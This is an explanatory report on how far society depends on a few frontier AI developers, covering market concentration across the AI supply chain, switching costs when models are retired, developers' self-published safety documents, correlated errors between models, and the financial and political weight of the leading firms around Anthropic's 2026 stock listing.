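# Dependence on a few frontier AI developers and their safety disclosures

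## What dependence on AI developers means, and what the developers publish

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable AI models or ones close to them. Most people and businesses that use these models don't have a copy. The models run in data centres, and users reach them through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send requests to a model and receive answers. As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell the strongest publicly available models, and Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, also train large models. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's servers, come from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. These are some months behind the strongest models.

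Dependence means relying on a supplier that the user cannot replace quickly and cheaply, or whose product the user cannot check. A bank might be able to change its model supplier within a week and still be dependent, because it has no way of knowing whether the supplier's safety tests were any good.

### The claim

The worry that society depends on these companies is an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

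1. Only a few firms can supply the best models.
2. The wealth of those firms keeps it that way.
3. Outsiders cannot check whether the models are safe or whether their quality holds up.
4. Users cannot leave cheaply.
5. So society depends on those firms.

The first premise rests mainly on cost. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that more than 100 experts helped produce, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. If costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The second premise adds a mechanism that *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes as cumulative advantage. Computing power makes better models, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more computing power.

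Bengio and colleagues pointed out that developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose in training and how the model did on internal tests, but leave much of this undisclosed. Few outsiders could afford to repeat the work. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes business software whose underlying models are retired roughly every 12 months. Switching to each replacement requires new testing, because prompts (the written instructions a model receives) work better with some models than others.

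Either the third premise or the fourth is enough to make a single customer dependent, however many suppliers there are. A hundred small firms could all be opaque and hard to leave. The first two premises turn many private dependences into a social one, because they put the same few companies behind all of them. Some countries are already in that position. UN News (2026), summarising the first report of a UN scientific panel on AI, reported that about 90% of the computing power behind the leading AI supercomputers is in the United States and China, and that developing countries often rely on technology they cannot build, inspect, audit or adapt.

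Marciniak applied a stricter standard for calling this harmful. Concentration alone violates nobody's rights, and large firms can provide reliable services cheaply. The danger is greatest when the service matters to economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and the people affected have no effective way to have them reviewed.

### The reply

The opposing argument has premises too:

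1. Rivals are many.
2. Prices fall.
3. Open-weight models are close behind.
4. Customers punish bad suppliers.
5. So a developer that abuses its position will lose it.

Frontier AI developers have rivals. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, counted twelve developers with published policies on catastrophic risk from their most capable models, and Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, covered new models from OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta in a single July newsletter. Some rival models are also much cheaper. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports 51,906 trials of strategic behaviour across 25 models. Budget models from Mistral and Alibaba cost about half a cent per trial, a thirtieth of the price of the most expensive model, with no detectable difference in strategic competence. This comparison doesn't show that prices are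 falling, and strategic tasks reveal little about performance on a long programming job. Still, buyers have an alternative if a cheap model can do their task.

The premise about customers has the weakest support. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for changes that moved applications off models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had retired. Of the moves with a stated destination, only 8% went to a different provider, and another 16% added a second provider while keeping the first. Applications that had broken were no more likely to leave their provider than the rest. Customers may have stayed because the successor model was good, but Kim's data don't distinguish them from customers who felt unable to leave. The threat of leaving may also discipline a supplier even if few customers carry it out. The data cover only public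 code, so large firms with procurement departments may behave differently.

Even if every premise of the reply is true, it mostly addresses the points about scarcity and exit, and barely addresses the third premise of the original claim. More rivals give customers more alternatives, but they do not let anyone see inside a model unless developers start to compete on openness.

### Four tests of dependence

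Four questions settle how far a particular user depends on a particular supplier.

**Is there a close substitute?** That depends on the task, since a model that is second-best overall may be adequate for sorting invoices. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, a paper on financial firms, Shelby (2026) sorted AI dependencies into three classes. A dependency is substitutable if another model could take over with acceptable effort and time, degradable if the service could fall back on a reduced or manual process, and irreducible if nothing could replace the model. Competing models can be less varied than they appear, because several may run on the same cloud provider or the same make of chip, as Marciniak noted.

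**What does switching cost?** In Kim's data the median repair after a retirement grew steeply with the complexity of the application:

| Type of application | Files changed | Lines of code added |
|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts only | 2 | 6 |
| Acts through tools, as an agent | 5 | 63 |
| Looks up documents before answering | 7 | 155 |
| Runs on a fine-tuned model (one the customer has trained further) | 14 | 693 |

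About 78% of the applications were of the simplest kind, which supports the reply. But most of these moves were within the same provider, so the figures probably understate the effort of switching to a rival. Counting lines of code also leaves out the work of testing, and the fine-tuned group had only 62 cases.

Outages are obvious, but Shelby was more concerned with "silent degradation", in which a model keeps answering promptly and in the right format while its answers get worse, perhaps because the provider has changed something. Few customers check for this. In Kim's sample, 4.5% of the programmers' notes on a change mentioned a set of tests for comparing the old model with the new. Some customers did not notice that their model was no longer available. One application for identifying breeds always answered "Golden Retriever" when it received the resulting error.

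A customer can keep an old version of an ordinary software library indefinitely, but a retired AI model stops working on a date the provider chooses. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and as little as two weeks for previews, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days. Kim estimated that 82% of moves away from retired models came after the shutdown date. Human coders judged only 40% of the genuine late moves to be repairs to a working product, so a late move did not always mean that something had broken. The length of notice made a large difference. After Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days, 89% of moves were late, compared with 13% for an OpenAI interface with a year's notice. However, moving off that interface meant rewriting code, which may also have encouraged people to plan. Customers are partly to blame for late moves, because most had a public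 deadline and a fix that took six lines of code.

### An example

A software firm whose only product drafts hospital discharge summaries, using one developer's model through an API, would depend on that developer but could survive losing the model. The developer could retire the model at two months' notice without asking the firm, and any version the firm had fine-tuned would disappear with it. The firm could switch to one of several rival models that can summarise a medical record. Changing the model's name in the code might take an afternoon, but the firm would then have to rework its prompts, and clinicians would have to read a new batch of summaries before anyone relied on them. The firm could verify accuracy by regularly comparing summaries with records, but it could not verify the developer's assurance that the model resists misuse.

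The hospital, by contrast, may not know which model its product uses, and its fallback is doctors who write summaries by hand. Shelby's rule is that a documented fallback is not a control unless there are people to run it. If the hospital cuts the doctors' hours for this work because the software works well, its dependence moves from degradable towards irreducible, even though no contract has changed. Shelby gave a parallel case in which a payments firm replaces its rule-based monitoring with a model and then scraps the rules.

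### What the developers publish

Developers publish three main kinds of safety document, and they write all three themselves.

Developers release a **system card** with a model to describe their tests, the risks and limits they found, and their safeguards. Open-weight developers usually publish a model card, which can contain little detail. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that the safety sections of these cards frequently offer a general disclaimer, such as "may generate harmful content", without a test protocol or any observed failures. It also found no meaningful relation between the number of downloads and the depth of the documentation, which is some evidence against the view that customers reward disclosure.

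A **safety framework** is a standing policy that names the dangerous capabilities a developer will test for, sets thresholds for them and commits the developer to some action if a model crosses one. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. The frameworks are public, but changes to them are harder to follow. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions and compared the changes with the developers' own accounts of them. In those accounts, the developers did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes and omitted 30% altogether. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers left 70% of weakenings unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

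The findings warrant some caution because a language model did the first round of coding and no human besides Zhu coded independently. A weaker commitment may also be a sensible correction of an early one. Disclosure of changes also varies. Anthropic has published a full marked-up comparison with each revision of its scaling policy since version 2.2, so readers can see every change. For a separate compliance document, however, it has kept the list of changes online but withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers can't check the list against them.

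A **risk report** is a developer's periodic written argument that the risks from its models are acceptable, drawing on the kind of test results that a system card records. It resembles the "safety case" of other industries, which Bengio and colleagues define as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. Developers sometimes redact passages before publishing these reports.

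How much of this someone can check depends on their access. A member of the public can look for contradictions and rerun some tests on a released model. External evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety claims, can see more if the developer lets them. A full check requires more than most developers share. According to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), an outsider assessing a comparison between a finished model and its base model needs the training settings, the original model, the evaluation software and the reward model, which scores answers during training. Developers almost never release the last two. They have some legitimate reasons for secrecy, including intellectual property and model security, which may justify withholding the evidence, but outsiders still need it to check the claim.

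Disclosure is even rarer for quality control, meaning a developer's checks that a model already in use keeps performing as customers were led to expect. A system card describes a model around the time of its release, so a customer can't use it to find out whether the model still works as well months later. Safety frameworks don't help with this either, since they focus on catastrophic risks. Zhu's categories for the commitments in them range from test methods and thresholds to security and governance, and none covers steady performance. The most regular notices customers get are retirement schedules, which give the date a model will be withdrawn but no information about how well it performs until then. Shelby conceded that customers will struggle to fill this gap themselves when they reach a model only through an outside interface and its version may change without notice.

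### Single points of failure

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) included a section on market concentration, which it defined as the degree to which a small number of companies control an industry. It defined a single point of failure as a part of a larger system whose failure disrupts the whole. In one scenario, a security flaw in a dominant model exposes banks and government agencies to attack at the same time. According to the report, there was no established method for modelling how such a failure would spread. The report attributed concentration to high up-front costs, low costs per additional query and the user data that large firms collect, and added that small rivals with promising technology tend to become acquisition targets.

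A market concentrated in a few firms may not have a single point of failure, since even a lone supplier could run several models with little in common. A market with many firms could still have one if they all rely on the same cloud company.

The 2026 edition has no separate section on concentration because its writers narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of capability. But Bengio, who chairs the report, complained in an interview, Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, that AI's potential to create or preserve monopolies gets too little attention. The new edition keeps the point about shared failure and adds that models from separate developers seem to process information in similar ways, so a customer who switches developers may still face the same weakness.

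*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, warns that a flaw at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which it says together hold 80% of the market, could spread quickly to every application on that company's API. It also notes that each provider maintains several families of models, which fail in different ways. Kim's data include a milder disruption. In the week after each of three Claude models shut down, programmers committed fixes at 25 times the earlier weekly rate. Those programmers had about two months' warning and usually a simple repair, and they would have neither with a sudden flaw. The shutdowns also affected only users of the retired models, whereas an outage of the company's whole service would take down its other models too.

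## How concentrated AI markets are, from models to chips

The number of firms in a market can be misleading, because a market with ten suppliers is close to a monopoly if one of them makes 90% of the sales. Competition authorities therefore use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which accounts for each firm's size. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the HHI to the layers of AI supply, from the use of models back to the metals in the chips, and found that models were the least concentrated layer. This counts against the premise that only a few firms can supply them.

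### How the index works

The HHI is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. Four firms with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give an HHI of 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A market with a single supplier has the maximum HHI of 100², or 10,000. Squaring gives large firms more weight, so one firm with 10% of the market adds 100 points, while ten firms with 1% each add 10 points in total.

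Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. The market shared by the four firms above is as concentrated as one with 3.3 equal-sized firms. Since 2023 the US antitrust agencies have treated a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, or about five and a half equal-sized firms. Their 2010 guidelines set the threshold at 2,500, or four equal-sized firms.

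### From models to minerals

Akimitsu's figures date from July 2026. The last column is the reciprocal.

| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
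| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1 |
| Gallium production, by country | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1 |

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. The Taiwanese company TSMC does most of the advanced packaging, which joins the memory and the processor into a working chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

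The scores are minimums, because Akimitsu left out the squared market shares of small suppliers that a source reports only as a group. This makes little difference where one firm dominates. If a single rival did all the packaging that TSMC doesn't do, the packaging score would rise from 8,100 to 8,200. Akimitsu gives no index for AI processors, but one firm's 86% share alone puts that market at about 7,400 or higher.

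Rival models share many of these suppliers, and Akimitsu expects lost supply to be a greater danger than high prices. A rise in an input's price raises a product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling the price of gallium would make the chip 0.1% more expensive. But a manufacturer that cannot get gallium cannot make the chip. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024.

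Akimitsu concludes that the debate about competition in AI has focused on the wrong layer. That is probably right for anyone planning to build data centres, but less so for model users. If ASML stopped shipping its chipmaking machines tomorrow, new construction would slow but existing data centres would keep running, whereas a model developer can cut off a customer the same day. Customers can also trust a model's output without knowing how ASML tests its machines, but the developer's own tests matter a great deal.

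### What lies behind the 1,150

The score for models comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to many companies' models through one interface. On 20 July 2026, about a dozen suppliers shared its traffic, and only the leader had 16% or more. Chinese developers together had about two-thirds. Akimitsu calls the figure a proxy for the wider market and warns that it changes from month to month.

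People who sign up for OpenRouter want to be able to switch between models, so their behaviour probably overstates how freely other users switch. The data also leave out people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that buy from a developer's own API.

Other figures for the same market give much higher scores. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the combined share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80%, which implies an index of at least 2,133, the score if their shares are equal. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reproduces estimates of spending at the end of 2023, when ChatGPT had 39% of the market, Microsoft 30% and Google 7%. Those three shares alone give 2,470. But Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, and counting the two companies as one source raises the score to at least 4,810. The estimates are old, but they show that the score depends heavily on which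 companies are counted as separate suppliers.

How concentrated the market appears depends as much on how it is defined as on the data. Someone who needs invoices sorted can choose from all dozen suppliers on OpenRouter and many more. A customer whose work requires one of the very strongest models can choose only from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If these three split those customers equally, the index is 3 × 33.3², or 3,333, which is the lowest possible value for three firms and almost twice the threshold for high concentration. So the first premise of the dependence argument is false for ordinary tasks but true for the hardest ones. Which tasks belong to each group changes as cheaper models improve.

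Akimitsu also measured concentration by the number of frontier models each developer released. The index for 2025 was about 490, equivalent to about 20 developers releasing equal numbers of models. This measure gives a model that hardly anyone uses the same weight as one with hundreds of millions of users. Grouping the same 164 models by country raises the index to about 4,000, because Chinese organisations released 79 of them and American ones 68. Akimitsu's country index for 2026 is higher, at 5,539, but it covers only 23 models up to July.

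### Why a high score does not prove market power

Market power is the ability to charge more, or offer less, than competition would allow. A high HHI is a reason to look for market power. Akimitsu, drawing on the economist Carl Shapiro, notes that a firm with a large share may be unable to raise prices if new competitors can enter the market easily or its customers are powerful. The firm may also have grown large because its product was better.

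OpenAI's models accounted for 69% of spending on language models at the end of 2023, yet the company cut the cost of generating a given amount of output by 92% within 20 months of releasing GPT-4. By November 2024, 16 developers had produced models that outperformed the original GPT-4. One of them, Elon Musk's xAI, had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra compared the market to Bertrand competition, in which firms selling near-identical products undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of supplying one more unit.

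A low score on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) doesn't rule out market power, because the index doesn't measure switching costs. A supplier with 19% of the market can still raise prices for its existing customers if switching would cost them more than the increase.

### Why models may still become more concentrated

Korinek and Vipra did not expect the price war to last on its own, because expensive training and cheap queries favour the largest developers. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 to run for each job. The average cost is $11 at 100 million jobs and $2 at a billion. Because of these **economies of scale**, a rival with a tenth of the customers has to charge more or lose money. Developers also benefit from **economies of scope**, because one model can edit text, find errors in code and plan holidays, which spreads the cost of training over many industries.

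Rising training costs reduce the number of developers a market can support. If customers pay developers $30 billion a year beyond the cost of running the models, that could cover 30 developers spending $1 billion each on training, but only three spending $10 billion each. However, the market is growing, and Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether training costs or expected revenue would grow faster.

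A natural monopoly, the extreme case of concentration, is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, assembled criteria for recognising one: similar products, economies of scale and scope, costs that a firm can't recover if it leaves, and network effects. Korinek and Vipra's evidence suggests that models meet most of them. The best models of late 2024 were close substitutes, with users preferring OpenAI's to Google's in only about 55% of comparisons. Money spent on training an unsuccessful model is largely lost. But network effects are much weaker than on a social network, since a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else joins.

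Users help a developer indirectly by generating data that can improve the next model. Korinek and Vipra considered this a minor source of progress. They also cited work by the economist Joshua Gans, who found that lagging firms can benefit more than leaders if the value of extra data falls quickly enough. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a Mercatus Center working paper by Marar, challenges the view among competition authorities that control of data gives large platforms a decisive advantage.

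A developer's own use of its models could matter more. If its unreleased models are better at programming and research than its competitors', it can build the next generation faster and extend its lead. Korinek and Vipra called this an intelligence feedback loop and thought it could end in monopoly if further progress doesn't become too difficult too quickly. Two years later, no single developer is far ahead of all the others in publicly available models, though three have moved ahead of the rest.

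The low prices of 2024 are weak evidence against this argument. Digital platforms also went through years of rapid entry and heavy losses before a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits, and the hope of being one of those survivors attracted so many entrants. The speed with which newcomers caught up is better evidence against it. If they can keep doing so as the cost of training rises, economies of scale may leave room for several developers.

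### Deals between cloud companies and developers

Many developers have obtained their computing power through deals with the companies that sell it. By late 2024, Microsoft had invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI and was its exclusive cloud provider, while Amazon and Google had both invested in Anthropic. Korinek and Vipra noted that Microsoft was also developing competing models, so it could use its control of OpenAI's computing power against OpenAI. A developer counted as an independent competitor in an HHI calculation may therefore depend on a rival.

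The US Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into these three partnerships in January 2024. A year later, the FTC (2025) published a staff report on them, which Akimitsu cites on how such deals affect access to inputs like computing power. The report did not require anyone to change a contract, because the FTC conducted the study under Section 6(b), which KubeDojo's *The Monopoly*, an online chapter on power in the AI industry, describes as a way for the agency to gather information without bringing an enforcement case.

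Microsoft and OpenAI have since loosened the most restrictive of the deals. According to KubeDojo, they clarified the scope of Microsoft's exclusivity in February 2026, then amended the agreement in April to make Microsoft a primary partner with a non-exclusive licence. This gives OpenAI more freedom to buy computing power elsewhere, although there are few other sellers.

Regulators have moved on to chips and the distribution of open models. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) lists a reported FTC investigation into Arm, which licenses processor designs and also competes in data-centre chips. It also lists a Justice Department inquiry into Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. The concern is that Nvidia could tie Hugging Face's users to its own chips and software. European regulators are examining Nvidia's promise to keep the site open to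 other companies' hardware. Hugging Face earns only about $150 million a year, too little for a routine EU merger review, which normally requires at least two firms to have EU turnover above €250 million.

These cases qualify Akimitsu's claim that antitrust law cannot reach the most concentrated layers. Antitrust law can do little about gallium refining in China, but Nvidia, the leading seller of AI processors, is an American company. Even so, blocking an acquisition only stops a firm from extending its position and doesn't create a second supplier.

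### The double harm argument

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, modelled what could happen if a country imported AI from a seller with market power. In the model, one part of the economy can adopt AI and the other, which might include care and teaching, cannot. The argument runs as follows:

1. Firms in the first part adopt AI, which does all the work that their less skilled employees used to do.
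2. Those workers look for jobs in the other part of the economy. Each additional worker there adds less than the one before, so their wages fall. This is the first harm, and it can happen even if AI is cheap.
3. The seller then raises its prices. A fee per use makes the adopting firms' products more expensive, and a fixed fee for access reduces the number of firms that can afford to operate, so consumers have less variety.
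4. The displaced workers don't get their old jobs back, because AI remains cheaper than rehiring them. They now pay more out of lower wages, which is the second harm.
5. The fees go abroad, so national income falls too.

The fourth step is unusual because adoption is all or nothing, so a moderate price rise does not lead firms to rehire any of the displaced workers. In many economic models, firms rehire some workers when the machine that competes with them becomes more expensive. The seller still can't raise its fees without limit, because the old way of working gets cheaper as displaced workers' wages fall, and firms will return to it if the fees go too high.

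Athey and Scott Morton express the change in a country's welfare as the product of three ratios:

W₁/W₀ = (m₀/m₁)^α × (F/(F + φ))^(α/(σ − 1)) × (Y₁/Y₀)

The subscript 0 means without AI and 1 means with it. The first ratio is the saving in production costs, *m*. The second is the loss of variety, where *F* is a firm's ordinary fixed cost and *φ* is the access fee. The third is the change in national income, *Y*. The symbol *α* is the share of spending that goes to the sector using AI, and *σ* measures how readily consumers swap one product for another. Suppose *α* is 0.5 and *σ* is 3. If AI halves production costs, the first ratio is 1.41. If the access fee equals the firm's ordinary fixed cost, the second is 0.84. Multiplied together, they give a gain of 19%, which disappears if national income falls by about 16%.

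Market power causes only the second harm, though Bologa's short summary attributes both to it. More competition would lower the fees but would not give the displaced workers their jobs back. Athey and Scott Morton therefore paired competition policy with measures to make displaced workers more productive in their new jobs. They also warned that capping one fee would lead the seller to raise the other, and repeated this in a later version of the paper.

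The result depends on strong assumptions, including a single seller, which is far from a market with 8.7 equal suppliers and some way from one with three. In some versions of the model, less skilled workers can gain from higher fees when the remaining sector needs skilled and unskilled labour in nearly fixed proportions. Open models or fast-moving competitors could keep fees down. Athey and Scott Morton acknowledged that taking too much of the profit might weaken the incentive to develop better AI. Their argument is best read as a reason to care about future monopoly, particularly in countries that buy all their AI from abroad.

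*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2025) models how governments could share the proceeds of automation. In this model, concentrated markets produce larger profits, which a government can tax and redistribute, so competition can reduce the money available. Most of that reduction comes in the move from one firm to a small group, and going from ten firms to 25 changes little. But a government can share out only the profits it can tax, and Athey and Scott Morton's importing country cannot tax them.

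### Are a dozen suppliers a dozen independent sources?

The HHI counts two companies as separate however similar their products are. This is usually reasonable for studying prices, since two sellers of identical models can still undercut each other. It is less reasonable when a hospital or bank uses a second model to protect itself against the first one's mistakes, because similar models may make the same mistakes.

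Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake. They compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 open models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, the rate was 42%, against about 13% by chance.

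Buying from a different company made little difference on Helm, where two models from the same company agreed on errors only 2.2 percentage points more often than otherwise comparable models from different companies. Accuracy mattered far more. Kim and colleagues' regression implies agreement of about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Origins counted for more among the open models, where a shared company added 6.6 points and a shared architecture added 7.6.

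Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A customer who bought both as a safeguard against errors would have gained almost no protection.

Random guessing is a low baseline for shared mistakes, because good multiple-choice questions include wrong answers that look right. Errors in the answer key could also inflate the results, especially for the best models, because two models that both give the true answer would appear to share a mistake. But a parallel study by Goel and colleagues, which Kim and colleagues cited, used a different measure of similarity and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Wenger and Kenett found that models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's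 do.

The consequences can be large when many organisations make the same kind of decision. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who used models to rank real CVs and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers each chose applicants independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer instead used a model picked at random from the set, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of the gap is error. Still, an applicant whom one model underrates has less chance of a fair assessment elsewhere than the number of employers would suggest.

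A second model is still useful. Suppose two models each get 20% of four-option questions wrong, and their errors are independent. Both will be wrong on 4% of questions. A customer who accepts an answer only when the models agree would accept a wrong answer on 1.3% of questions if the models chose wrong answers at random, and on 2.4% if they agreed as often as models on Helm do, on average, when both are wrong. The real figure would be higher, since both models tend to get hard questions wrong, but the check would still catch many errors.

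Using one model to grade another is riskier. When Kim and colleagues replaced the answer key with model judges, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it made the same mistakes. The effect was often strongest for models from the judge's own company. A customer who tests a supplier's model with a rival's therefore also needs some questions whose answers people already know.

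## Anthropic's stock market listing and the wealth of the leading developers

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, held the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record in November 2026. The listing is relevant to the second premise of the dependence argument, that the wealth of the leading firms keeps rivals from catching up. It also required Anthropic to publish a prospectus, which contains facts about its customers, suppliers and safety problems that developers rarely disclose elsewhere.

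### The money

Investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in all (Ortutay, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, 2026). Anthropic itself sold about 956 million of them and received roughly $79 billion before fees. It already had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus.

The offer price valued the whole company at $1.5 trillion. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put the company's value at that close at roughly $1.75 trillion. Thomas Terrats wrote in Fortune in December that the shares had fallen below the offer price within a week. By 4 December they were about 45% above it, at around $120.

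The offering sold only about 5% of Anthropic, so the company can't spend its market value. But a high share price lets it pay staff and buy other companies with new shares, and sell a smaller stake to raise a given amount of cash later.

Anthropic's reported net loss of about $81 billion for the first half of 2026 makes the business look worse than it is. Of that loss, $72 billion came from revaluing notes and similar instruments that convert into shares. These instruments became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss. Anthropic's ordinary operations roughly broke even, earning $974 million in the second quarter and losing $567 million in the third, on revenue of $17.0 billion, as Rijo reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

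### How its rivals pay for AI

| Developer | Main source of money | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share sales | $81 billion offering, November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Private investors | $122 billion committed, March 2026 |
| SpaceX, owner of SpaceXAI | Share sales and its other businesses | $85.7 billion offering, June 2026 |
| Google | Profits, mostly from advertising, and new capital | Plan to raise $80 billion, announced by June 2026 |
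| Meta | Profits from advertising | Forecast in January of $115–135 billion in capital spending for 2026 |

The figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the companies by wealth. OpenAI announced its funding at a valuation of $852 billion. Anthropic passed that in May, when it raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI doesn't plan to list until 2027. SpaceX initially raised $75 billion, and Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) gives the higher total after SpaceX's banks used their option to buy more shares. The Google figure comes from Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

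Google and Meta can lose money on AI for years if their advertising keeps selling, while Anthropic and OpenAI depend more on investors' confidence. The leading developers draw on separate sources of capital, which helps to explain why none has driven out the others. A newcomer without a profitable parent company or a very rich backer has a much harder time competing.

### From wealth to dependence

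The wealth of the leading developers deepens dependence on them most directly through computing power. Leases and other contracts already commit Anthropic to spending about $900 billion on computing and related infrastructure, with $70 billion of it due within a year, Ortutay reported. The total equals about 13 years of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. The company spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development alone in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Few firms could match that spending, and data centres reserved for Anthropic are unavailable to smaller developers until suppliers build more.

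Wealth also helps a developer attract researchers. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese summary of the prospectus, puts Anthropic's revenue at more than $6.6 million per employee. A pay package of $1 million a year would take about 15% of that, while a start-up with no product would have to raise the money from investors. Smaller firms can still offer early employees a larger stake, and Anthropic's own founders left OpenAI to start the company.

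A rich firm could also sell below cost until its rivals gave up and then raise prices, but there is little sign of this in Anthropic's accounts. In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion serving customers, so on average it charges far more than it spends running its models. It may still lose money on heavy users of some subscriptions. Google and Meta could subsidise their models for longer, and this would be harder to see because their accounts combine AI with their other businesses.

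Anthropic could have matched the price Nvidia agreed to pay for Hugging Face by issuing new shares worth about 0.7% of its value after the first day of trading. Merger law has replaced money as the main limit on acquisitions of this kind.

### Economic and political power

The economist Luigi Zingales argued in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017) that economic and political power can reinforce each other. He called this the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that came to rule Florence. A firm with a large market share has profits worth protecting and money to spend on politics. It spends that money to win favourable rules, which protect its position and bring in more money. Zingales thought the strength of the circle depended on conditions outside the market, including campaign finance law, the media, and the independence of courts and prosecutors. Zuckerman warns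 in *AI's railroad to corruption* that the power of the largest AI and cloud companies could revive the tainted democracy of America's Gilded Age.

AI companies and their investors are already spending money on politics. Leading the Future, a political committee that favours light national regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. These sums are large for a congressional race but tiny for the AI industry. Anthropic raised about 4,000 times its donation in the November offering, so it could afford to spend more.

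Evidence that the spending buys protection is weaker. The two groups want different rules, so some of their spending cancels out. Large technology companies lobbied in 2025 for a federal ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. That December, President Trump gave opponents of state AI laws part of what they wanted by signing an order directing the Justice Department to challenge those laws. Ortutay reported that investors in the Anthropic offering still worried about a regulatory crackdown by a Democratic-led Congress in 2027 and about public hostility to AI.

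Anthropic's experience fits the theory badly, because the state used its power against a rich firm. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using its technology, and the company's valuation in the hundreds of billions did not prevent this. The episode also gives every developer a reason to seek political allies, which is how Zingales's circle begins. A few public defeats do not show how much influence the companies have over less visible decisions, such as procurement rules or the wording of technical standards.

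### What the prospectus revealed about customers and suppliers

A prospectus is the document a company must give investors before it sells them shares. The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

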